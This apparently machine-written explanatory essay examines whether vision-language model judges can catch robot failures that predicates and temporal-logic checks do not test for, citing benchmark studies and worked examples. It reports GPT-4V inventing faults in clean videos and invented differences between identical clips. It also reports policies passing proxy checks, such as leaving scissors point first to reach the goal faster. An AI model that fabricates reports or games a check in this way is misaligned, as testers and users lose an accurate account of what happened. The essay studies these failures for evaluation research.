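# Whether open-ended judges can find robot failures nobody specified

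## What an unspecified failure is, and who could notice it

A robot policy is the program that decides what a robot does at each moment. In current research it is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's state, and outputs a short sequence of movement commands. Each command is typically seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper's opening. Nobody can tell from inspecting such a network whether it will put a bowl away properly, so developers run it many times, in a simulator or on a real arm, and record each attempt. A recorded attempt at a task is called a rollout.

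A person or a program then has to decide whether each rollout was acceptable. Software testers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle for robots has to judge both whether the robot did its task and whether it did it to an acceptable standard. A person watching the video can judge both, but a single experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of rollouts (*FailBench*; Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), and few laboratories have enough staff time to watch them all.

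Most simulated benchmarks therefore use a program as the oracle. The program reads the position of every object from the simulator and evaluates predicates, which are true-or-false tests on measured state, such as "the bowl is inside the drawer". Engineers can write timing requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, such as "the force always stays below 15 newtons".

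The newer option is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It can judge a rollout when given frames from it and a question. It needs no task-specific code or access to simulator state, so it also works on video of real robots.

### The bowl and the drawer

*MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual kind of check with a task from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. The instruction is "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". The check tests only whether, at the end, the bottom drawer is closed and the bowl is inside it.

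Suppose the robot drops the bowl beside the open drawer and carries on with the closing movement, and the movement pushes the bowl in. Both predicates now hold, and the check reports success. This is a false success, a rollout that passes although it should not have. (The bowl version is a composite. The case that the MANGO team saw when they inspected disagreements by hand was a bottle left outside a cabinet, which the closing door then pushed inside.)

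Luck of this sort is common enough to matter. An earlier study, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025), examined 908 simulated rollouts that had passed end-state checks. Two engineers graded each rollout as high, medium or low quality, and a third engineer broke ties. Across all tasks and policies, 307 rollouts, about a third, were graded low. The engineers saw collisions, repeated drops and some runs that seemed to succeed by chance. A further 79 passes should not have counted, for instance because the object was already in its container when the run began.

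Anyone watching the bowl rollout would see what went wrong. A program could also detect it if its author had thought to require that the gripper carry the bowl to the drawer before letting go. The dispute is over whether a VLM would report it without being told to look for dropped bowls.

### Three grades of "unspecified"

An unspecified failure is a defect or harm in a rollout that no written check in use tests for. That covers quite different situations:

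1. The check omits something that the instruction states.
2. The instruction omits it too, but most people would object on sight.
3. Nobody has it on any list until it happens.

An omission can be in the check alone, when the instruction states what the robot must do but the check doesn't test for it. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot has to shake a bottle, but the benchmark's check passes it as soon as the bottle is 3 cm off the table. The instruction is the standard here, and Song and colleagues let a person who reads it and looks at the scene decide whether the robot fulfilled it. Someone could also find the omission before any robot moves by comparing the instruction with the code.

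That comparison turns up nothing when the instruction doesn't cover the problem. *“Task Success” is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to hand a person a pair of scissors and holds them out point first, which satisfies the instruction. Another robot in the paper pulls a cabinet door open hard enough to strain the hinge, though no damage is visible yet. In the 2025 grading study, one task only asked the robot to move one object near another, but the engineers marked rollouts down when the object ended up in the wrong orientation, because an open bottle of water would have spilled. Objecting to any of these behaviors requires knowledge about people and kitchens that appears in neither the instruction nor the code.

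Failures on nobody's list are hard to illustrate, because any known example is already on someone's list. The bottle swept in by the cabinet door was presumably such a failure for whoever wrote that benchmark's check, but it has since appeared in a paper, and anyone can now write a predicate for it. So a failure's grade depends on who is drawing up the list, and when.

It can also be unclear whether an outcome counts as a failure. "Put the bowl in the drawer" could mean that the robot must place the bowl there, or only that the bowl must end up inside. The MANGO paper counts the bottle case as a task performed incorrectly, but a literal-minded reader might pass it. Having a person decide settles such cases only to the extent that people agree.

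Success at one grade does not show that a model will succeed at the next. To catch the unshaken bottle, a model has to compare the frames with the word "shake", which it has been given. A model that can do this might still not object to the scissors. One that does object has learned a rule that adults often teach children, and it might still miss a hazard that nobody has made into a rule. Success at a harder grade does not guarantee success at an easier one either, because a model that knows household manners well may be unable to see whether a bottle moved.

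### The undesirable remainder

Guan and colleagues put the middle case into set notation, and it helps to have it. Let *S* be the set of all states, where a state describes the environment, the robot and, optionally, the history so far. An instruction picks out a set of goal states, *S*<sub>g</sub>. Let *P* stand for common human preferences. The goal states that satisfy both the instruction and *P* form a subset, *S*\*<sub>g</sub>, and what is left over is the undesirable remainder:

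*S*⁻<sub>g</sub> = *S*<sub>g</sub> \ *S*\*<sub>g</sub>

An open-ended judge must approximate *P* well enough to recognise when a state lies in *S*⁻<sub>g</sub>. The optional history matters because a bowl in a closed drawer is the same final state whether the robot placed it there or knocked it in. The bowl rollout can therefore be in the remainder only if the state includes how the bowl got there.

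Robots will probably end up in the remainder more often than chance would explain, because a discounted reward favors reaching the goal quickly. Guan and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for any state in *S*<sub>g</sub> and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards worth less. If γ is 0.99 and the reward counts once, on arrival, reaching the goal in 50 steps is worth 0.99<sup>50</sup>, about 0.61, and reaching it in 80 steps is worth about 0.45. If turning the scissors round takes 30 extra steps, a policy trained on this reward does better by leaving them point first.

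The notation has no symbol for the written check, because in this setting the goal condition comes directly from the instruction. Real checks are less exact, so we also need a set *C* of the states that the check accepts. The lifted but unshaken bottle is in *C* but not in *S*<sub>g</sub>. The scissors are in both *C* and *S*<sub>g</sub>, but not in *S*\*<sub>g</sub>. A failure that nobody foresaw can also belong to the remainder, because Guan and colleagues call *P* unbounded or tacit, which lets it include preferences that no one has yet put into words. As a result, nobody can write down the full set against which to score a judge.

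### The closed question and the open one

To judge correctness, the VISOR team gives a VLM the ordered frames and the instruction and asks whether the robot's attempt was a success or a failure, allowing no other output. A VLM used this way is a success detector. Navasardyan and colleagues asked thirteen models the same closed question about 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen public sources. Their benchmark covers only execution failures, in which an action does not bring about its intended result, and excludes cases where the intended action was already a bad idea.

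A perfect success detector would answer "success" for the scissors rollout, which is correct because the person got the scissors. A model could score 100 per cent on this closed question and still pass every rollout in *S*⁻<sub>g</sub>, so even perfect results on success detection are not evidence that a model notices unnamed failures.

Asking for more detail does not by itself make a question open-ended. Saurabh and colleagues also have a prompt for grading quality as high, medium or low. It restricts the model to the decision rules in the prompt, which are the same rules that guided the human graders in the 2025 study. These rules cover hesitation, drops, collisions and failed grasps, all of which people had named beforehand.

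The open prompt that Guan and colleagues used has four parts: a description of the job of criticising robot behaviour, two text examples of the output format (one with undesirable behaviour and one without), up to 30 frames of the video, and a note that the frames are in order and may show no undesirable behaviour or several instances. It doesn't list failures to check for. A VLM given this kind of prompt is an open-ended judge. Guan and colleagues thought that fetching examples similar to each new video from a store of past failures might help a little, but they used the same two examples throughout because they wanted to know how the model handles failures nobody could foresee.

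### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose 100 rollouts include 20 real failures, and a judge flags 25 rollouts, 15 of them rightly.

- Recall is the share of real failures that the judge reports: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- Precision is the share of reports that are real failures: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on failures (0.75) and the accuracy on successes. The judge left 70 of the 80 good rollouts alone, which is 0.875, so the average is about 0.81.

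A judge that labels every rollout a success is right on 80 of these 100. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing, which is why Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy for sources with uneven numbers of failures.

Recall depends on which outcome a judge is supposed to detect. In a preliminary trial for VISOR, four open-source models labelled every video a success and scored a recall of 1.000, because the trial measured recall for successes. Their recall for failures was zero.

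Open-ended judging is also hard to score. A judge may report something true that the annotators never wrote down, so a person has to check each report by hand before anyone can compute precision, as Guan and colleagues did. Recall is even harder to measure because it needs a total to divide by. They used the most critical events that human annotators had marked in each video, so a judge loses no points for missing something the annotators also missed.

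### The claim and the worry

The argument for open-ended judges is that no team can list in advance everything that might go wrong in a kitchen, because robot tasks have no natural boundary and instructions always leave things out. A large VLM has learned from vast amounts of human pictures and writing, including a great deal about what people find careless, dangerous or rude. Guan and colleagues, who tested the idea on videos of household tasks, even call such models "approximately omniscient". If that is even roughly right, one general question can replace thousands of predicates, and the judge can report failures that nobody writing the check or the prompt had in mind. It can also review every rollout, while people would only sample a few.

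Even when the prompt names no failures, a judge may recognize only those that people have already noticed, because a VLM learns what counts as a failure from what people have written and filmed. Developers who train judges specially for robots add failures that they know how to produce. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of failure data by perturbing successful robot trajectories and training a VLM on the results. The model did well on three real-world benchmarks outside its training data, but people had compiled those benchmarks too. Even the test built for open-ended judging draws its undesirable events from public robot videos, existing datasets and its authors' experience with robot policies. A judge could do well on all of these and still have the same blind spots as the engineers who wrote the check and the annotators who graded the answers. If a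 rollout contains a failure that none of them would recognize, the check passes it, the judge doesn't flag it and the annotators mark the judge correct.

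## What predicates and temporal logic let through

A written check measures some quantities in the scene, tests conditions on them, and determines when the verdict becomes final. Song and colleagues repaired these steps in order in the checks of three simulated benchmarks, and their cases show how each step can let a bad run pass.

A programmed check can pass a failed run when it measures a proxy for success. In one task, the robot must place an object on a stand. The check requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received the command to open. In a run that Song and colleagues staged, the arm held a computer mouse above the stand and then received the open command. The check passed on the next physics step, and the run ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand. Their repaired check measures the force between the fingers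 and the mouse instead of relying on the command.

Correct measurements don't help if the conditions are too few or too loose. One check counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. Another passes a robot that holds a roller with one gripper, although the instruction is to use both.

The program can also judge a run too early. These benchmarks end a run as soon as the conditions hold, so one check accepted a stack of three overhanging blocks that was already toppling. The repaired version waits until the conditions have held for one second. Song and colleagues confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks, including some that mark good runs as failures.

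### What people found among the passes

A staged run proves that a gap exists, but the 2025 grading study by Valle and colleagues gives a better idea of how often it occurs with trained policies. They ran three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA) on four simulated tasks with 500 scenes each, for 6,000 runs in all. Picking up an object counted as done once the robot had lifted it at least 2 cm for five consecutive frames. Moving one object near another counted as done once they were within 5 cm.

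The engineers graded the passes using criteria that the team had set beforehand with robotics experts. They agreed closely with one another, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85. The table gives results for the two stronger models, but its last column totals the wrongly credited passes for all three models.

| Task | π0: successes | π0: high quality | SpatialVLA: successes | SpatialVLA: high quality | Wrongly credited, all models |
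|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 161 | 51 | 191 | 132 | 0 |
| Move near | 60 | 16 | 104 | 55 | 2 |
| Put in | 72 | 25 | 42 | 24 | 32 |
| Put on | 93 | 39 | 69 | 30 | 45 |

The two models had similar success rates at picking up objects, 32 and 38 per cent, but SpatialVLA produced more than twice as many high-quality runs. π0 succeeded far more often at putting one object inside another, but had only one more high-quality run than SpatialVLA.

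Nearly all the wrongly credited passes come from the two placing tasks. The three models had 291 genuine successes there and 77 false ones, so about one pass in five was wrong. On "put on", OpenVLA had 6 genuine successes and 13 false ones. Valle and colleagues mention one cause, which is that the object was already in place when the run began. Requiring the condition to be false at the start would easily exclude these cases.

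The low grades are harder to interpret. A robot that drops a can twice before lifting it has still carried out the instruction, and not everyone would call the run a failure. Either way, an end-state check cannot detect the drops.

### Requirements over time

Signal temporal logic can cover the whole run. Its basic statements are predicates of the form *f*(*x*(*t*)) ≥ 0, where *x*(*t*) is the list of recorded signals at time *t*. Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and", "always" and "eventually":

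φ ::= *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | G<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | F<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ

G means "always" (globally) and F means "eventually" (finally), both between *a* and *b* seconds from now. The full language also has an "until" operator. Engineers can use these formulas to instruct a robot as well as to check one. *Logic-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that takes a temporal-logic formula alongside its instruction, because ordinary language mainly describes the behaviour people want and can leave open how the robot should carry it out.

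A temporal logic formula has a robustness value, ρ. Its sign shows whether the robot's behavior satisfies the formula, and its size shows by how much the behavior satisfies or violates it.

| Formula | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 | *f*(*x*(*t*)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, *t*) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, *t*) and ρ(φ₂, *t*) |
| G<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
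| F<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, *t*′) over the same interval |

An "always" requirement gets the score of its worst moment, an "eventually" requirement gets the score of its best moment, and an "and" requirement gets the lower of its two parts' scores.

Take the bowl and the drawer again. Suppose the contact force must never exceed 15 newtons, and at some point the bowl must be inside and the drawer closed for a full second. For a run of *T* seconds, the formula is:

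φ = G<sub>[0,T]</sub>(15 − *force* ≥ 0) ∧ F<sub>[0,T−1]</sub> G<sub>[0,1]</sub>(*inside* ≥ 0 ∧ *closed* ≥ 0)

Here *inside* is the distance in millimetres from the bowl's edge to the nearest drawer wall, positive when the bowl is within the walls. *Closed* is 5 mm minus the remaining gap. The inner "always" serves the same purpose as the one-second wait that rejects the toppling blocks.

Suppose the force peaks at 12 N. The minimum of 15 − *force* is then 3, so the force requirement holds with a margin of 3 N. During the best one-second stretch, the bowl stays at least 20 mm clear of the walls and the gap never exceeds 1 mm, so the margins are 20 mm and 4 mm. The "and" takes the minimum, 4 mm. Both halves of the formula are positive, so the run passes.

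Now suppose the bowl had soup in it, and half of the soup is on the floor. The recorded signals are the force, the bowl's position and the gap in the drawer, and none of them represents liquid. Any formula over those signals, however elaborate, would give the same robustness to a run that produced the same signals without spilling.

Someone could add a check on the bowl's tilt. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a tilt of more than 15 degrees during transport as a stand-in for spilling or tipping. That would catch a robot that carries the soup at an angle, but it would miss a spill from a level bowl that stops abruptly.

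### Newtons and millimetres

The robustness of the whole drawer formula is the smaller of 3 N and 4 mm, but newtons and millimetres can't be meaningfully compared. Without units, the smaller number is 3, so force looks like the tighter requirement. If the engineer had measured distance in centimetres, the numbers would be 3 and 0.4, and distance would look tighter. Changing units doesn't change the sign of the robustness, so the verdict stays the same, but any ranking of runs by margin could change.

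To compare violations, Fan and colleagues divide each one by a scale of its own:

*d* = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ)

Δ is the distance from the limit to a second, "severe" value, which is fixed without reference to the policies under test. Fan and colleagues set the contact limit at 200 N and the severe value at 400 N, so a force of 250 N gives a *d* of 50/200, or 0.25. For tilt the values are 15 and 30 degrees, so a tilt of 21 degrees gives 6/15, or 0.4, and counts as the deeper violation. A rollout's severity is its largest *d*. They warn that equal scores don't mean equal harm, since people chose the severe values separately for each limit.

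### Collisions on the way to the goal

A program can compute an added variable in different ways, and the choice of method can determine most of the result. Collisions in robot navigation are a clear example. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The standard check passes a run if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal.

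Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, adds one more signal. The simulator keeps a map of the floor on which the agent can move, and it raises a flag whenever the map's edge cuts a forward move short. Pham and colleagues call a success with at least one such flag a dirty success, and they report:

dirty-success rate = dirty successes / all successes

Over 1,839 episodes, the dirty-success rate ran from 38.5 to 56.8 per cent. OmniNav had the highest dirty-success rate and also the highest success rate, 67.5 per cent. On a second benchmark with longer routes, the two agents tested both came out near 79 per cent. The median first contact came between 32 and 46 per cent of the way through the episode, depending on the agent, so the contacts weren't just bumps at the destination.

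Some navigation code infers a collision when an agent fails to move. When Pham and colleagues reproduced that method, it missed 78 to 88 per cent of the episodes with contact, because in the usual simulator setting an agent that hits a wall slides along it and keeps moving. For one agent, ETP-R1, the method would have given a dirty-success rate of 6.4 per cent instead of 41.7 per cent.

With sliding switched off, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, and OmniNav's dropped to 31.4 per cent. Depending on the agent, 44 to 91 per cent of the dirty successes became failures, compared with 11 to 42 per cent of the clean ones. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state which setting they used.

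The flag is a limited measure of safety, though. It records only that the map shortened a move, not the force, speed or damage involved, so a light brush against a door frame counts the same as a hard knock. An object missing from the map can't trigger the flag. The rates show that contact is common in "successful" runs, but not how much of it would matter on a real robot.

### When the simulated state is wrong

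A check can also test the right condition on the right variable at the right time and still give a misleading result, because the simulator has produced an impossible event. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the LingBot-VA policy places a can in a basket and lets go. Within one physics step of 4 milliseconds, the physics engine registers an overlap between the can and the basket's wall. The engine forces the two apart, and the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure.

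Zhou and colleagues traced these ejections to a fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, a widely used physics engine. Small pieces of a thin wall are below the threshold, and the engine then reports an overlap of about two centimetres between objects that don't touch.

On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures and 19 of its successes contained such an artifact. Most of those successes were on the can task, where an ejected can may land back in the basket. The team replayed the recorded actions with a limit on how fast the engine could push the object away. With the limit, 21 of the 40 failures passed and 10 of the 19 successes failed. Although 31 verdicts changed, the success rate rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent.

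A replay repeats the old actions, which the policy might not have chosen if the can had stayed put. New runs in a repaired engine avoid that problem. In those runs, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100, compared with 89 before the repair.

The artifacts are concentrated in certain tasks and engines. In LingBot-VA's other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one. On LIBERO and RoboCasa, which run on a different engine, Zhou and colleagues found 2 artifacts in 400 episodes and 5 in 300, respectively, and all seven were slow. This error is a minor concern for developers who use those two benchmarks.

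### What written checks do well

The program that found the flying can was itself a written check. It looks for an object that has just touched something and then moves faster than gravity or contact with the robot would explain. To rule out ordinary falls, for example, it keeps an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times √(2*g*Δ*z*), the speed of free fall over the height the object dropped.

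That rule doesn't mention cans or baskets, so a predicate can catch a failure that nobody specifically described, as long as the failure breaks a general regularity that the predicate encodes. This rule's accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. Robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips on the can task to be physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks only 26 and 30 per cent of the checked flags were real.

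Video would not have settled the matter, because the whole event falls between two camera frames. A viewer sees the can fly off and can't see why. Contact forces are similar. In the LIBERO episodes where force exceeded the limit, Fan and colleagues found that the longest excursion typically lasted a single control step. A camera doesn't measure newtons, and a few frames sampled from the run could easily skip the moment. (The simulator's forces are approximate too. Its engine smooths out very brief peaks, so the recorded size of an impact is partly a product of the software.)

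Written checks also take little computing to run. An end-state check needs only a few comparisons and no model call or human observer. Detailed logging takes more computing, and Zhou and colleagues' monitor adds roughly 8 to 12 milliseconds to each 4-millisecond physics step.

A predicate or temporal logic check always gives the same verdict on the same log, so researchers can change one number and score the old runs again. When Fan and colleagues made six moderate changes to their limits, the ranking of policies mostly held, with Kendall's tau (1 when two orderings are identical) averaging 0.84. Halving the force limits lowered tau to 0.55 for the safety ranking. Anyone who thinks 200 N is the wrong limit can find it and replace it. When a check is wrong, someone can also find the line responsible, as Song and colleagues did for the defects they repaired.

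### Writing more predicates

Writing the missing predicate could address most of the cases so far. SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues, is a serious attempt to do that. It defines eight families of safety limits, covering contact forces, disturbed bystander objects, tilting, slipping, joint torque and the arm hitting itself, and applies them to 58 existing tasks without changing the tasks or retraining the policies.

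Fifteen policies had average success rates above 90 per cent on LIBERO, yet each broke a limit in 18 to 28 per cent of its rollouts. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of successful rollouts broke at least one limit. Finding these violations did not require a model to watch video, so end-state checks are a weak baseline to use when arguing for open-ended judges.

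Each new predicate needs a limit, though, and a rule about where it applies. Without such a rule, every robot that correctly slides a bottle into a wine rack would fail for exceeding the tilt limit. Fan and colleagues turn each limit on or off for a whole episode, depending on the task type. If a task combines a step that requires tilting with one that doesn't, tilt goes unchecked in both steps.

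They also found that on one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a limit. Either the task requires that contact or the limit is too strict for this task, and the scores alone don't show which.

Extra conditions can also make a check fail good runs. Song and colleagues describe a policy that sets a stapler on a mat and lets go, as instructed. The check fails the run because the stapler is turned by 5 degrees, even though the instruction doesn't specify an orientation.

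Adding more predicates from the same source may catch few additional failures. In MANGO, Valle and colleagues used language models to split each instruction into steps and write a check for every step. "Store the bottle of water in the fridge" becomes opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the door, with rules about the order. The finer checks showed where in the task a failure occurred, which helps with debugging, but they detected about as many failures as the end-state checks did. Both kinds of check draw on the same instructions and simulator functions, so both would miss a spill that neither the instructions nor the functions cover.

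Sometimes a variable is available but nobody thinks to use it. In their 2025 study, Valle and colleagues also computed measures of the robot's motion, such as how abruptly the gripper's velocity changes, and compared them with the engineers' grades. Several correlated fairly well with the grades, so even a vague notion like "smooth" can be partly calculated. On the "move near" task, however, the measures missed wrong object orientations, which the engineers had marked down. When the team removed those runs, the rank correlation between the velocity measure and π0's grades rose from 0.38 to 0.48. The simulator usually records each object's orientation, and the team now suggests adding it.

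Other harms are missed because no available variable measures them. Fan and colleagues say that detecting closeness to people, heat damage and actual spills would require signals beyond those they used. According to them, the OopsieVerse benchmark computes damage from heat and liquid by building a damage model into the simulator. That method doesn't work in a real kitchen, where there is no simulator. When Fan and colleagues tried their own approach on a physical arm, they scored only two of the eight families, using labels taken from video, and found that 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

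## What an open-ended judge adds

If a robot spills soup on the floor, a log of forces and positions won't record the puddle, but a video can show it. An open-ended judge works from the video, so it can detect the spill without a predefined variable for liquid or predicate about floors, provided that the spill is visible in the frames and the question is broad enough to cover it.

### From a video to a confirmed report

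The tester first samples frames from the recording. Guan and colleagues (2024) found that 30 frames were enough for their short household tasks, and they shrank each frame to at most 512 pixels on its longer side. Thirty frames spread evenly over a 15-second video are half a second apart, so a puddle will appear in many of them, but a brief knock may fall between two.

The tester then adds the instruction, such as "pour some orange juice into the guest's glass", and asks the open question. Guan and colleagues asked for "any undesirable, potentially harmful, or risky behaviors". The instruction matters because pouring juice is correct in one task and wrong in another.

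The judge replies in a fixed format, with a yes or no followed by a lettered list of behaviours. A program can split the list into separate critiques, each describing an event and sometimes its cause. Splitting the list is useful because the judge can make both true and false critiques of the same video.

The last step is grounding, which means confirming that each event happened. A person or specialised software can look for it in the video. Guan and colleagues suggest using depth maps to check distances and collisions, and sound or the robot's own sensors to check contact. *ARGUS* (Rawal, 2025), a test of how video models describe what they see, cites earlier findings that language models are often good at verifying a stated claim but less reliable when they write freely. If that holds for robot videos, a model would answer "Did the gripper hit the pot?" more reliably than "What went wrong?",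 and a second model could check some of the events.

### The 2024 test

Guan and colleagues tested this approach in January 2024 on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. They describe their work as the first comprehensive study of such critics. The model is long out of date, but the test's design is still useful.

They collected 175 videos and arranged them into 114 test cases. Each case has a flawed video, a second video with the same flaw, a clean video, the instruction, a list of flaws written by human annotators, and a step-by-step narration of the flawed video. At three videos per case, 114 cases would need 342 videos if none were reused, so many must appear in more than one case, and the results are not 114 independent trials.

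The robot reaches its goal in every flawed video, so a perfect success detector would pass all of them. An end-state check that tested exactly what the instruction states would also pass them.

The table shows how often each judge reported at least one fault in a flawed video and how often it reported none in a clean one. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two columns. Recall and precision use only the flawed videos, and recall counts only the most critical events.

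| Judge | Flawed videos flagged | Clean videos passed | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 93% | 6% | 0.50 | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4V with perfect grounding | 78% | 98% | 0.88 | 63% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 43% | 72% | 0.57 | 18% | 45% |

GPT-4V caught 69 per cent of the critical events without being given a list of things to look for, an improvement over checks that would have caught none of them. This is the study's best evidence for open-ended judging.

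Its record on clean videos is terrible, though. GPT-4V reported a fault in 107 of the 114 clean cases, and almost all of those critiques described events that had not happened. If the only question is whether a video contains a flaw, its balanced accuracy is no better than guessing. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored slightly higher on that measure, even though it missed most of the critical events. (Gemini could take only 16 images per conversation, so the comparison between the two models isn't quite fair.)

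The published precision of 62 per cent would fall in ordinary use, where many rollouts are clean. If a batch of 100 rollouts contained 20 flawed ones and GPT-4V behaved as it did in the test, it would flag about 19 of the flawed rollouts and 75 of the clean ones. Only 20 per cent of the flagged rollouts would be flawed, the same share as in the whole batch, so the flag would give the tester no information.

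Precision is slightly higher when measured per critique. GPT-4V wrote 262 critiques of the flawed videos, or 2.3 per case, so 20 flawed rollouts would yield about 46 critiques, 29 of them valid. If each flagged clean rollout adds only one false critique, 29 of 121 critiques would be valid, a precision of 24 per cent.

### Invented faults

GPT-4V may have made these false reports because it perceived the videos poorly and mistook ordinary movements for accidents. It may also have tended to report a fault, whatever the frames contained, because it was prompted for one.

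A second experiment by Guan and colleagues helps separate the two. They gave GPT-4V two videos at a time and asked which showed the better behaviour. The prompt included examples in which both videos were good and examples in which neither was. When one video was clean and the other flawed, GPT-4V preferred the clean one in 96 per cent of pairs.

The team paired each clean video with its mirror image, so that both videos in the pair were equally good. GPT-4V correctly rated them as equal in 3.7 per cent of these pairs. In the rest, it described one video as perfect and the other as flawed. When both videos had the same flaw, it always invented a difference and ranked one above the other.

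Poor vision doesn't explain the mirrored pairs well, because a model that couldn't make out the details would have had no difference to report. The 96 per cent result also suggests that the model was getting a good deal of information about the flaws, at least when it had a clean video for comparison. Testers don't usually have a clean recording of the same task for each new rollout, so they can't simply switch to comparing pairs.

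The prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemini passed 72 per cent of the clean videos with the same kind of prompt. The two models seem to have had very different thresholds for reporting a fault. Models can also be biased towards reporting success when the question is closed. In Saurabh and colleagues' preliminary trial for VISOR, four models labelled every video a success.

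False alarms also depend on how much of the run the model sees. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro monitored a robot closing a box. When given a single image, the models raised many false alarms. Because they hadn't seen the box with its lids open, they couldn't tell whether the robot had closed them, and they declared a failure once the time limit had passed. When given video, all three raised far fewer. But the models were judging progress on a known task, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to an open-ended request to find faults.

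### Knowing and seeing

Guan and colleagues mainly blame vision. In the 262 critiques of flawed videos, they counted 116 visual grounding errors, where the critique refers to something that isn't in the video. Some of these errors affected only part of a critique, such as an invented cause for a real event.

Only two of GPT-4V's critiques flagged a real event that was harmless. In one, it criticised the robot for releasing scissors above a table because they might fall and injure someone, but the person receiving them already had a firm hold.

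To find out what better vision might achieve, the team had people act as a perfect grounding system. GPT-4V produced its critiques as before, and the people checked whether each event had occurred. They then sent GPT-4V a follow-up message listing the events that a "perfect perception model" had failed to detect. Precision rose from 62 to 98 per cent, and the share of clean videos that GPT-4V passed rose from 6 to 98 per cent.

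The second improvement follows partly from how grounding works. Nearly every critique of a clean video described an event that never happened, so deleting the rejected events leaves an empty list. The result is still informative because grounding removes only false events. If GPT-4V had often objected to harmless things the robot really did, those critiques would have remained.

Perfect grounding also lowered GPT-4V's recall from 69 to 63 per cent, because the model tended to delete a critique that contained a false detail instead of correcting the detail and keeping the rest. Grounding also can't recover an event that the model never mentioned. The 98 per cent figure is an upper limit because people did the checking, and a real detector will sometimes confirm an event that didn't happen or reject one that did.

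To test the model's judgement more directly, the team gave GPT-4 only the written narration of each flawed video and asked which steps contained undesirable behaviour. It located and explained the flaw in 110 of the 114 cases. If the same underlying model fails when given frames but succeeds when given text, the obvious conclusion is that it can judge what counts as undesirable but has trouble seeing it.

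The conclusion is plausible, but the narrations made the task much easier. The orange-juice narration includes the phrase "spills some orange juice onto the table". Once a person has written that, the model only has to identify the spill as something people don't want. Another narration mentions that the gripper bumped a pot of eggs and moved it a few inches closer to the table's edge. The narrator didn't call the bump a mistake, but had already picked it out from everything else in the video. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering makes the evaluation less than rigorous.

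The narrations also cover only flawed videos, so they can't show whether GPT-4 would report a problem in a clean run. A harder test would describe everything in view, including movements that turned out not to matter, and would add narrations of clean runs. The 110 correct answers show that GPT-4 recognised familiar household problems when someone described them, but not that it would pick out the important detail itself.

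### How much of the trouble was unforeseen

Guan and colleagues based the flaws used in the test on problems they already knew about. For most of the recordings, a person reproduced the behaviour with a hand-held grabber that resembles a robot gripper, and the team cropped the frames to hide the operator. This was a safe and practical way to simulate a robot mishandling knives and glassware, but someone had to think of each flaw before staging it.

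A person acting out a mistake may also make it easier to see than a robot would. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that failures in ordinary operation are often harder to notice than deliberate ones. Their examples include a peg that stops just short of its hole and a gripper that looks closed but never touches the object.

The prompt gave the model at least a hint of what to look for. To show the output format, it included a sample reply in which a robot moved a cup too fast and splashed water, and dragged a pot while reaching for a carrot. The test videos included similar failures, such as spilled juice and a bumped pot. The published scores don't show how much the hint helped.

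The study therefore provides good evidence about failures that the instruction doesn't mention but most people would object to on sight, and very little evidence about failures that nobody has listed.

The study could have shown more, because its scoring gave credit for valid critiques that the annotators had not anticipated. The reported percentages fit a total of 121 critical events, of which GPT-4V caught 84. About 163 of its 262 critiques were valid. Some of the extra valid critiques must be repeats or describe minor events that the annotators hadn't counted as critical. Others may describe flaws that the annotators overlooked, which would be the study's most interesting result, but the totals don't separate these from the rest.

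Guan and colleagues also suspect that their test cases suited the model because each flaw is visible in a short stretch of video. The judge didn't have to connect events that were far apart. If a robot wipes the floor and later uses the same cloth on the dining table, neither clip shows a problem on its own, so a judge would have to remember the first clip to object to the second.

### Acting on a critique

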